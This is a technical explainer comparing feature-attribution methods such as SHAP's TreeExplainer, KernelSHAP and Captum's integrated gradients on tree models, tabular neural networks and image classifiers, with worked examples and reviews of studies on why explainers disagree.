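Suppose a network has two classes with logits x₁ + x₂ and x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is zero. The probability of the first class depends only on x₁ and rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but the corrected rule still splits the increase equally between x₁ and x₂. A user can avoid this by wrapping the network to return each logit minus the average of all the logits, and explaining that output instead. Then x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets zero.

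## Tree ensembles on tabular data

Many people who model tabular data use decision trees instead of neural networks. XGBoost, a popular tree library, adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small trees and trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) found that such models predicted better than a linear model and a neural network on three medical datasets. It also presents TreeExplainer, SHAP's method for tree models.

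### What Captum can do with a tree model

A decision tree puts a row of data through a series of tests, such as whether income is above a threshold, and returns the number stored at the leaf where the row ends up. The output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero everywhere else.

Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a tree that scores a patient's risk as 90 for cough and fever together, 10 for cough alone and 0 otherwise. Along the straight line from neither symptom to both, the output rises only in jumps and the gradient is zero between them, so IG would give both symptoms zero and leave all 90 points unexplained. Captum's other gradient methods fail for the same reason, and PyTorch can't compute gradients through an XGBoost model anyway.

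Captum's perturbation methods still work if the model is wrapped in a function. With "neither symptom" as the baseline, feature ablation gives cough 90 and fever 80, because removing cough lowers the output to 0 and removing fever lowers it to 10. The scores sum to 170, nearly twice the actual change of 90, because ablation counts the interaction between the symptoms twice. Captum's exact Shapley values are 50 for cough and 40 for fever. TreeExplainer returns the same values when that baseline is its only background sample.

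The wrapper has to return the quantity that TreeExplainer explains. For an XGBoost classifier, TreeExplainer explains log-odds by default, while many users would wrap the function that returns probabilities. The two sets of scores have different units and can rank features differently.

### How TreeExplainer computes exact values

TreeExplainer can work without background data. When a split tests a feature treated as unknown, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Suppose the training patients were divided equally among those with both symptoms, only a cough, only a fever and neither. The expected output is then 25 when neither symptom is known, 50 when only cough is known, 45 when only fever is known and 90 when both are known to be present. The Shapley values are 35 for cough and 30 for fever, which add up to 90 − 25 = 65.

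The direct calculation needs every coalition, but a tree allows a shortcut. Its expected output is a sum over leaves, so its Shapley values are too, and only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's share:

| Leaf | Neither known | Cough known | Fever known | Both known | Cough's score | Fever's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever (90) | 22.5 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
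| Cough only (10) | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 35 | 30 |

The leaves with value 0 add nothing. For each feature on the path to a leaf, the algorithm stores two numbers. The first is the share of training rows that took this branch, and it applies when the feature is absent from the coalition. The second is 1 if the patient takes the branch and 0 if not, and it applies when the feature is present. For a given coalition, each leaf contributes its value times the product of the numbers that apply.

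A path with D features still has 2ᴰ coalitions, but the Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size. The algorithm therefore pools coalitions of equal size and updates one running total per size as it moves down the tree. At the leaf, it removes each feature in turn to find that feature's contribution. This takes about D steps per feature, or D² per leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves each, the total time is O(TLD²). *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) had already described this algorithm, and *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later used polynomial arithmetic to make the time linear in D.

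For datasets with many features, Tree SHAP needs far less computation than evaluating every coalition. Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality-risk model with 79 features and 6,765 trees of depth at most 4. The formula gives at most 1.7 million basic steps per person, whereas 79 features have about 6 × 10²³ coalitions.

An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows the tree's order of tests and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its test. The example tree tests cough first, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40, the reverse of the Shapley ranking. Lundberg and colleagues compare this tree with one that tests fever first and returns 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Cough matters less in that second tree, and its Shapley value correctly falls from 35 to 30, but its Saabas score rises from 25 to 40.

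### CPU and GPU timings

On XGBoost models with 1,000 trees, Lundberg and colleagues found that TreeExplainer was thousands of times faster than KernelSHAP. The comparison favoured KernelSHAP because they gave it a single background row and counted only the time spent running the model. For their kidney disease data, with 333 features, they estimated that sampling methods would need 1.8 days of processor time to bring the standard deviation of the scores below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect. Interaction values, which divide the credit among pairs of features, would have taken 3.3 years.

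Because TreeExplainer's scores are exact, they are also identical on every run, which removes one source of disagreement. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran sampled SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 rows from four datasets. For random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, SHAP's scores barely changed between runs on two of the datasets. On the other two, the scores of neighbouring features overlapped more, mainly among the less important ones.

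*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) adapts the algorithm to GPUs by treating each path from root to leaf as a separate job. The paper compares one Nvidia V100 with 40 CPU cores running the ordinary tree algorithm, so its speed-ups are in addition to that algorithm's gain over KernelSHAP. With 10,000 rows to explain, the V100 was 13 to 19 times faster on medium and large models but hardly faster on small ones.

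Few users need this speed for ordinary scores. One of the test models predicted California house prices from eight features, using 100 trees with 21,643 leaves. The 40 cores explained about 7,000 rows per second, so they could explain the whole dataset in three seconds. They were also faster than the V100 for batches below about 180 rows. Eight V100s reached 1.2 million rows per second. The GPU helps more with interaction values. For the largest image model, it cut the time for 200 rows from six hours to one minute, partly because the new version skips pairs of features that never share a path.

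SHAP's GPU and CPU versions have not always agreed. According to its release notes, release 0.52.0 corrected the GPU version so that missing values follow the same branch as in the original XGBoost model. Checking a few rows on the CPU is a sensible precaution for anyone using an earlier release on data with missing values.

### Two meanings of an absent feature

TreeExplainer offers two ways to handle absent features. The path-dependent version uses the training counts stored in the tree, as in the symptom example. The interventional version fills in absent features from background data, as KernelSHAP does by default. In recent releases, TreeExplainer uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise, so supplying background data can change the ranking.

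Suppose a loan model has two trees. One adds 10 points if the applicant has a high income and owns a home, and it tests income first. The other adds 4 points for existing customers. Each attribute applies to half of the training applicants. 80% of them have either both a high income and a home or neither, and being an existing customer is independent of the other two attributes. The applicant to explain has all three attributes.

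The first tree adds 4 points on average, because 40% of applicants have both a high income and a home. The interventional version gives an expected 5 points if only income is known, because half of the background applicants own a home, and also 5 if only home ownership is known, because half have a high income. Income and home ownership therefore score 3 points each.

The path-dependent version gives 8 points if only income is known, because 80% of the high earners who reached the home ownership test passed it. It gives 5 if only home ownership is known, because the income test comes first and the applicants split evenly there. Income now scores 4.5 and home ownership scores 1.5, so home ownership ranks below being a customer, which scores 2.

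The table adds a simpler model that gives 5 points for high income and 4 for existing customers, and does not use home ownership. It also includes the true conditional expectation, which the path-dependent version only approximates.

| Version | Both needed: income, home, customer | Home ignored: income, home, customer |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3, 3, 2 | 2.5, 0, 2 |
| Path-dependent | 4.5, 1.5, 2 | 2.5, 0, 2 |
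| True conditional | 3, 3, 2 | 1.75, 0.75, 2 |

In the first model, the path-dependent ranking depends on the order of the tests. A tree that tested home ownership first would make the same predictions, but the two scores would be swapped. Lundberg and colleagues say that TreeExplainer treats features equally regardless of their depth in the tree, but their argument assumes independent features.

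In the simpler model, the true conditional version moves customer status above income in the ranking. It also gives home ownership a nonzero value, although the model never uses it. Neither of TreeExplainer's versions can do this, because both always give zero to a feature the model never splits on.

The interventional version is usually better for debugging, although it can run the model on impossible rows. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of pregnant men. In some of their benchmark tests, they tried to avoid such rows by filling in hidden features with plausible values, but acknowledged that this rewards methods for crediting correlated features.

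The interventional version takes O(TRL) time, where R is the number of background rows. With the 200 rows Lundberg and colleagues used, it is slower than the path-dependent version for shallow trees, but it can also explain a probability or the model's error, which the path-dependent version can't.

### From single predictions to a whole dataset

Because TreeExplainer is fast, users can explain every row of data and plot the results together. SHAP's simplest summary is a bar chart of each feature's average absolute score. For each feature, the beeswarm plot draws one dot per row, placed according to the feature's score and coloured by the feature's value.

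In the mortality data, which cover 14,407 people, the beeswarm plot shows long tails to the right for many medical tests. Most people's results hardly affect their predicted risk, but a few extreme results raise it sharply. A bar chart of averages doesn't show this, because a feature with a large effect for a few people can have the same average as one with a small effect for everyone.

A dependence plot shows a feature's value on one axis and its score on the other. Lundberg and colleagues found that people with the same blood pressure reading of 180 had quite different scores. The model assigned more risk to high blood pressure in younger people. Interaction values separate this age effect from the effect of blood pressure alone.

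They also applied the method to a model's errors. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a set of hospital records to imitate a software fault. The model's overall error looked normal, but the plot of one room's contribution to the error changed clearly at the swap. The same kind of plot revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's records of general anaesthesia.

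SHAP's plotting functions accept any table of scores, including scores from Captum. A dataset-wide plot depends on how the individual scores were computed, so a beeswarm plot of path-dependent scores may order correlated features differently from a plot of interventional scores.

### The objection from logic

Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a tree that has two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂. The tree returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. The prediction to be explained is the 1 at the point (1, 1), and all four combinations of feature values are equally likely.

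Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this prediction, and changing x₂ alone can't alter it. The researchers therefore call x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. The value for x₁ is 0 because two changes cancel: learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. They also construct similar examples with continuous functions, so the problem isn't limited to trees.

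A proposed alternative value function gives a coalition 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are the Shapley values of this game. In the example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The accompanying program, nuSHAP, estimates these scores from random orders of the features.

SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features, while nuSHAP measures how much each feature helps to guarantee the prediction. In the example, x₂ does affect the average, through the cases where x₁ = 0. nuSHAP's scores always add up to 1 and don't measure how far a feature moves the output. For a model that predicts a quantity, the user also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

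The objection still matters to anyone who reads a zero as "this feature has no effect". In this case, SHAP's zero is the average of two opposite scores for x₁, +1/2 against the baseline (0, 0) and −1/2 against (0, 1). Looking at the two scores separately would prevent the mistake.

### The nuSHAP comparison

Létoffé and colleagues also report an experiment on real data, which first appeared in *The Explanation Game* (2025). They explained 50 predictions for each of ten tabular datasets and 20 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. They compared the rankings by rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top places. The table shows the average overlap when SHAP ranks features by the absolute value of their scores, which is the fairer comparison because nuSHAP's scores are never negative.

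| Model | Datasets | SHAP method | Average overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult, corral | ExactExplainer | 0.31, 0.50 | 3.4, 0.1 | 1.9, 1.5 |
| Decision tree | iris, mux6 | ExactExplainer | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect-4, spambase, spectf | PermutationExplainer | 0.19, 0.42, 0.19 | 21.7, 0.5, 0.7 | 4.5, 2.7, 2.9 |
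| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | clean1, coil2000, dna | SamplingExplainer | 0.17, 0.08, 0.43 | 6.8, 28.2, 23.0 | 2.7, 1.7, 4.5 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | SamplingExplainer | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Létoffé and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools is too strong for the decision trees. The settings probably also made an overlap of 1 impossible, although *The Explanation Game* calls it surprising that none occurred. The researchers compared only the top five places and halved the weight at each successive place. Without a correction for the missing places, two identical lists score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. These are exactly the highest overlaps in the results, overall and for iris, so some of the rankings probably matched completely.

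Sampling error can't explain all of the low overlaps elsewhere, since the overlap for adult was only 0.31 with ExactExplainer. But the low overlaps don't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong, because nuSHAP's ranking is the correct one only for someone who wants to know which features guarantee a prediction. nuSHAP also checked the guarantee only on the rows that SHAP had generated, not on every possible input. For MNIST, that meant about 2,930 samples of images with 784 pixels each.

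The boosted-tree results provide little evidence about TreeExplainer because the researchers used SamplingExplainer, which treats the model as a black box. Its scores contain sampling error that TreeExplainer would have avoided. Its running times, 7 to 28 seconds per prediction on datasets with 85 to 180 features, don't show how long TreeExplainer would take.

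## Neural networks on tabular data

SHAP and Captum are both well suited to a PyTorch network trained on tabular data. The network has gradients for Captum's main methods, few enough features for Shapley estimators, and training rows that can serve as background data. If the two libraries rank its features differently, a lack of support for the model is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Much of the evidence on how often rankings agree also comes from measurements on such networks.

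### The study that named the disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods conflict. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the 84% figure comes from people who compare explanations as part of their job, whereas casual users of SHAP or Captum may never run a second method.

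All but one of the interviewees thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared directly. They looked at which features ranked highest, their order and sign, and whether one feature of interest outranked another. The researchers based six measures on these comparisons.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. The first scores income +5, debt −4, age +3, job +2 and region +1. The second scores income +6, age +4, debt +3, job +2 and region +1. The table applies the six measures, with k = 3 for those that use only the top of the list:

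| Name in the paper | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that the two lists have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in the same position in both | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.9 |
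| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.9 |

Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial if the correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. By that standard, the two loan explanations disagree on three of the six measures. The main text of Krishna and colleagues' paper uses 0.5 as a threshold and doesn't report the median below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to it.

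The experiments compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants. On each, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a network with three hidden layers. The experiments also included a text classifier and an image classifier.

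For the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. These are the worst cases, and the averages varied widely between pairs. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad on every measure and model, as did gradient times input with IG. Comparisons across these two pairs, such as plain gradients with IG, consistently showed more disagreement.

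The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression, and sometimes more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because complex models are harder to summarise and more features allow more possible rankings. Overall disagreement changed little when they added two datasets with more features, but on the largest dataset, which had 128 features, KernelSHAP and LIME correlated much less with the other methods.

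The networks performed poorly, with the lowest test accuracy of the four models on both datasets (73% on COMPAS and 64% on German Credit). About 70% of the German applicants are good risks, so a rule that approved everyone would do about as well or better. This is a good reason to choose the tree models for these datasets and explain them with TreeExplainer.

On news articles, KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other five methods was only 0.113, compared with 0.273 for LIME. On images, the study doesn't compare KernelSHAP with IG, because KernelSHAP scored whole regions and IG scored single pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME, which scored the same regions, had a correlation of 0.90. IG and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

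In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations chosen to conflict and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in 7%. Their most common reasons were that they favored a method's theory or publication date (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%) and that they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition removes much of the benefit of explaining a model, since an explanation that contradicts the user's expectations may be the one that reveals a fault in it.

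Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

### Three rankings from one linear model

Even a linear model can reproduce the pattern of agreeing and disagreeing pairs. Suppose the model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the row to explain is (1, 2, 5), and the training averages are (0, 4, 4.5).

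| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input, IG with a zero baseline | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| IG with the averages as baseline, KernelSHAP with the training rows as background | 3 | −4 | 0.5 | 2, 1, 3 |

The first two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −1, even though the model is easy to explain. The first ranks features by slope, the second by how much each feature adds compared with zero, and the third by how much each adds compared with a typical case.

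The two pairs that agreed strongly in Krishna and colleagues' study share a row in this table, which suggests that the study's IG baseline was at or near zero. Standardising the features, so that each has an average of zero, makes the last two rows identical. Without this step, IG and KernelSHAP can disagree on a model for which they would otherwise be mathematically the same.

### Simulations with known effects

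Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that such differences in baseline are the main cause of the disagreement. They trained their own network on COMPAS and found, as Krishna and colleagues had, that the methods disagreed on how to rank each defendant's features. But when they correlated the methods' scores for one feature at a time across all defendants, the methods other than plain gradients agreed closely.

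Both results follow if the network is roughly additive. Changing the baseline then adds the same constant to a feature's score in every row. This leaves the correlation across rows unchanged but can reorder the features within a row. One of their simulated outcomes is X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. For a row with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2.1, a zero baseline gives X₁ a score of 1 and X₂ a score of 2.1. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0.1, so X₁ outranks X₂.

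In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright generated each outcome as the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise. They trained networks on these data, repeated each setting 200 times, and correlated each feature's true effect with its attribution over 1,000 test rows. In a further test with 20 features, half of which had no effect, they counted how many of the ten features with the largest scores in each row had an effect. They ran the methods in the R package innsight, so their results apply to the algorithms rather than to the code in SHAP or Captum.

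| Method | Tracks the size of the true effects | Separates useful from useless features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No; often negative correlation for yes/no features | Almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects |
| Gradient times input | Well for linear effects, less well for others | Poorly for non-linear effects |
| IG and DeepLIFT, average baseline | Well in every setting | Clearly less well than DeepSHAP |
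| DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP | Well, with an edge on weak effects | Most reliably overall |

Plain gradients do badly on one task and well on the other because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every row. A method with a baseline scores an important feature near zero in rows where the feature's value is close to the baseline, so a useless feature with a slightly noisy score can rank above it. Koenen and Wright conclude that a ranking within a single row can't show which of two features is more important in general. Averaging the absolute scores over many rows, as SHAP's bar chart does, comes closer to showing this.

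DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule, which Captum doesn't support, was best at separating useful features from the rest. The network-specific methods also did better than a model-agnostic Shapley estimate, but that estimate used only 50 samples for a network with 20 features, so sampling error could explain the difference.

Data preparation made a large difference. When continuous features were standardised and categorical ones were given a separate yes/no column per category, most methods agreed with the true effects and with one another. Without centring, methods with a zero baseline got worse as the effects became less linear. A constant shift can't cause this, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Koenen and Wright suggest that a straight-line approximation is less accurate when zero lies far from typical values. Using the feature averages as the baseline largely fixed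 the problem for IG and DeepLIFT.

Coding categories as the numbers 1 to 12 also lowered the scores of zero-baseline methods. Part of the drop may be due to the network, which explained 37% of the variance in the outcome with this coding and 48% with separate columns. Even an attribution that described the weaker network perfectly would have matched the true effects less well.

If a person's occupation is encoded as one column per category, each column gets its own score, and occupation may look like several minor features in a ranking. Koenen and Wright added up the columns' scores before comparing methods, and users of either library should do the same for gradient methods. For perturbation methods, switching the columns on and off as one group gives occupation a single score and avoids impossible rows with two occupations or none.

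The simulations provide strong evidence that baselines affect whether IG and Shapley values agree. However, the simulated features were independent and did not interact, so little else could make the two methods differ once they shared a baseline. Real networks can learn interactions, and the simulations do not estimate how much those interactions change a ranking.

### Columns in a relational database

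Most business data sit in several linked tables. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on networks that read such databases directly, treating each row as a node in a graph and each link between tables as an edge. The study used four databases, which covered clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events and had 21 to 140 columns to score. Each database had one regression task, such as predicting the number of patients harmed in a trial, and one classification task, such as predicting whether the trial would succeed. The study ran every task on both a graph network and a transformer.

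They used four methods to score whole columns over many predictions. Ablation replaces one column with its average or most common value and records the average absolute change in the prediction. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. Mask learning searches for a small set of columns that preserves the predictions when random values partly or wholly replace the other columns.

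For a coalition S of columns left in place, the Shapley methods use the value

v(S) = average over rows of | f(all columns) − f(only S in place) |

This value shrinks to zero as columns are added back, so useful columns get negative scores unless the user reverses the sign. The absolute value also makes the calculation harder. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues prove that, even for a linear model, computing exact Shapley values for this v is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution. With the ordinary signed output, a linear model's Shapley values take one multiplication per column.

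To compare rankings, they add up how far each column moves between the two lists. All columns outside the top k share the average of the remaining positions, ℓ = (N + k + 1)/2, where N is the number of columns. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the positions in the two lists, the similarity is

1 − Σ |σ₁(i) − σ₂(i)| / (2kℓ − k(k + 1))

The denominator is the total for two lists with no top-k columns in common, which is impossible once k exceeds N/2, so the scale changes as k grows. At k = N the denominator is N², but a complete reversal moves the columns by about N²/2 in total. Opposite rankings therefore score about 0.5, and unrelated ones average about two thirds. The researchers report that agreement in regression grew with k, but some of that growth comes from the formula.

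Levi-Yosefi and colleagues' main finding is that agreement depends on the type of task. The formula can't explain this, because it is the same for regression and classification. In regression, ablation and the two Shapley estimates ranked the columns very similarly, while mask learning often differed. In classification, agreement was markedly lower at every k. Both network designs showed the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that the type of task matters more than the architecture.

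Their design helps rule out the architecture, but it doesn't separate two explanations. The classification methods scored changes in probability, which can't rise above 1, while the regression methods scored changes in quantities such as counts. This difference in scale could reduce agreement on its own.

Suppose a classifier starts from log-odds of 0, a probability of one half. In half of the records, columns A and C each add 4 to the log-odds. In the other half, only column B matters, and it adds 1. The table shows the average scores, with signs chosen so that useful columns are positive:

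| Output measured | Ablation: A, B, C | Shapley values: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2, 0.5, 2 | 2, 0.5, 2 |
| Probability | 0.009, 0.116, 0.009 | 0.125, 0.116, 0.125 |

Both rows of the table use the same model and task. The two methods agree exactly on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale ablation ranks B first and the Shapley values rank it last. Removing A alone hardly lowers the probability, because C keeps it at 0.98. A's Shapley value also includes the cases without C, where A raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98.

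Repeating the classification comparison on log-odds would show how much of the gap comes from the scale. If most of the gap disappeared, users would do better to explain log-odds, which takes only a small change to the function they pass to either library.

KernelSHAP and the permutation sampler estimate the same Shapley values, so any difference between their scores is approximation error rather than a different definition of importance. KernelSHAP used 3,000 coalitions for every database. The permutation sampler ran until its scores, checked hourly, had visibly settled.

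Levi-Yosefi and colleagues recommend ablation as a faster substitute for Shapley values in many settings. With 140 columns, ablation needs 141 runs over the evaluation rows, while KernelSHAP needed 3,000. Their results support using ablation instead for regression, but the example above shows that with a confident classifier, ablation can miss columns that can substitute for each other.

The study left out gradient methods on the grounds that values in category, date and text columns aren't points in a continuous space. But mask learning also uses gradients, taken with respect to the numerical representations that the network computes from those columns. IG could run on the same representations, and Captum has layer versions of its methods for this purpose.

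### Examining a disagreement step by step

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: how the method defines an absent feature, which reference it compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, which neighbourhood it samples, and what quantity it passes back through the network. The first two apply to most comparisons between SHAP and Captum. Together with the studies above, they suggest an order of checks for when two rankings conflict.

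The easiest check is whether both methods explained the same output for the same features. One may have explained probabilities and the other log-odds, or one may have scored occupation as a single feature while the other scored each of its columns separately.

The two methods also need the same baseline. To match KernelSHAP with 100 background rows, a user can run IG once from each of those rows and average the scores. By completeness, both sets of scores should then have the same total, which is quick to check. If the totals differ by more than numerical error, the scores are for different outputs or baselines, and it is too early to compare the rankings.

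Approximation error is the remaining technical cause of disagreement. Running KernelSHAP twice with different random seeds shows how much its ranking changes by chance, and Captum's convergence delta provides a similar check for IG. A difference in rankings reflects a real difference between the methods only if it is clearly larger than this error and the output, features and baseline all match. For IG and Shapley values, such a difference must come from interactions between features.

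Krishna and colleagues compared 15 pairs of methods on COMPAS, and 12 of those pairs include plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. None of these three methods divides the difference between the output and a baseline output among the features, so a mismatch with IG or KernelSHAP is no surprise. Of the other three pairs, gradient times input and IG agreed strongly, and the remaining two compare KernelSHAP with each of those methods. The paper's account of the experiments gives sample sizes but no baselines for IG or KernelSHAP, so a reader can't tell whether those two comparisons were like for like.

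The study controls approximation error well. The researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 2,000 for the tabular data. COMPAS has only 128 coalitions, so KernelSHAP should have been close to exact on it. The text results are less reliable, because the articles averaged about 44 words and KernelSHAP used only 500 samples for each article.

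The high disagreement in this study is therefore good evidence of what practitioners see when they run several methods side by side, but weak evidence that IG and Shapley values conflict on tabular networks. Feng and colleagues, who did fix the baseline, found only modest differences in scores on their simulated data. A convincing estimate of how much the two methods disagree would need networks trained on real tables, a shared background, log-odds as the output, and rankings reported alongside scores.

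Matching the methods also makes their compute requirements comparable. For a network with 20 features, KernelSHAP usually samples 2d + 2,048 = 2,088 coalitions, where d is the number of features. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 209,000 forward passes. IG with 50 steps from each of the same 100 rows takes 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, and DeepSHAP takes a few hundred passes in total. If the rankings match in a trial on a few dozen rows, the user can explain the rest of the data with the method that needs less compute.

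### Training a network so that methods agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) changed the network instead of the explanation, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards correlation between plain gradients and integrated gradients (IG), in both scores and ranks. They tested this on classification datasets for bank marketing, California house prices and electricity prices.

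When researchers added agreement between plain gradients and IG to the training objective, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order on the housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the objective, also rose, from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell as the researchers gave more weight to agreement, but it stayed above that of a linear model on all three datasets. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

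The starting figure of 87% looks odd given the strong disagreement Krishna and colleagues found between the same two methods. A likely reason is that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe IG as the average gradient along the path, without multiplying by the distance from the baseline. Captum's IntegratedGradients class has a setting that omits this multiplication. For a linear model, the version without it always matches the plain gradient, while the standard version can reverse the gradient's ranking, as in the table of three rankings above.

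Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that their objective works by making the network more nearly linear, since IG equals the local gradient if the slope stays constant along the path. If so, the methods agree more because the network is simpler, and their agreement is not evidence of how well they explain the original network. Testing whether two agreeing methods are right requires intervening on the model.

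### The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Sarpong and Commey also argue that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, citing an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. In their summary of the theorem, no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their conclusion is too strong for IG and Shapley values, which agree on additive models when they share a baseline.

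The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and whose scores add up when models are added, including IG and Shapley values. For rich classes of models such as neural networks, using these scores to answer certain questions about how the model behaves near the input can be no better than guessing.

A feature can get the same attribution score in two models even when a small increase in that feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at the input, f has a slope of +1 and g has a slope of −1, so a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

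IG and Shapley values agree perfectly here, and both correctly explain how the output got from 0 to 1. But their agreement doesn't help predict what a small change would do. If a bank customer asks whether a slightly higher income would have reversed a rejection, the bank can instead change the income in the application and run the network again, which takes one forward pass.

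## Image classifiers

Almost any method in SHAP or Captum is practical to run on tabular data with 20 columns. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 input values (50,176 pixels with three colour values each). Perturbation methods need more forward passes as the number of features grows, while gradient methods don't.

### Passes for one image

Captum's comparison matrix gives a formula for the number of passes each method needs. The table applies these formulas to one image and omits the one or two extra passes for the unchanged image and the baseline. Each patch is 16 × 16 pixels.

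| Method | Features | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 150,528 values | 1 | 1 |
| IG, 50 steps | 150,528 values | 50 | 50 |
| Ablation | 50,176 pixel positions | 50,176 | 0 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 50,176 pixel positions | 1,254,400 | 0 |
| Ablation | 196 patches | 196 | 0 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 196 patches | 4,900 | 0 |

On a machine that processes 1,000 images per second, Shapley sampling would take 21 minutes for pixel positions and five seconds for patches.

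According to Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page, the method treats every number in the image as a separate feature by default. Without grouping, it would need 3.8 million passes, three times the figure in the table. To group the numbers, the user supplies a feature mask, an array that assigns each number to a group.

The default of 25 orders is reasonable for a first look at 196 patches. Captum's *KernelShap* also defaults to 25 samples, but each is a single coalition and takes one forward pass. The regression would have to estimate 196 scores from 25 outputs, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit equally well. SHAP's KernelExplainer would usually sample 2,440 coalitions for the same patches. Comparisons of the two libraries' KernelSHAP rankings on images should therefore use the same number of coalitions in both.

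### How SHAP limits the number of passes

For images, SHAP uses PartitionExplainer by default. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces in the same way. The left half's score is its effect on the output, averaged over two cases, with the right half hidden and with it visible. When the explainer later splits the left half, it still shows or hides the right half only as a whole. The resulting scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups.

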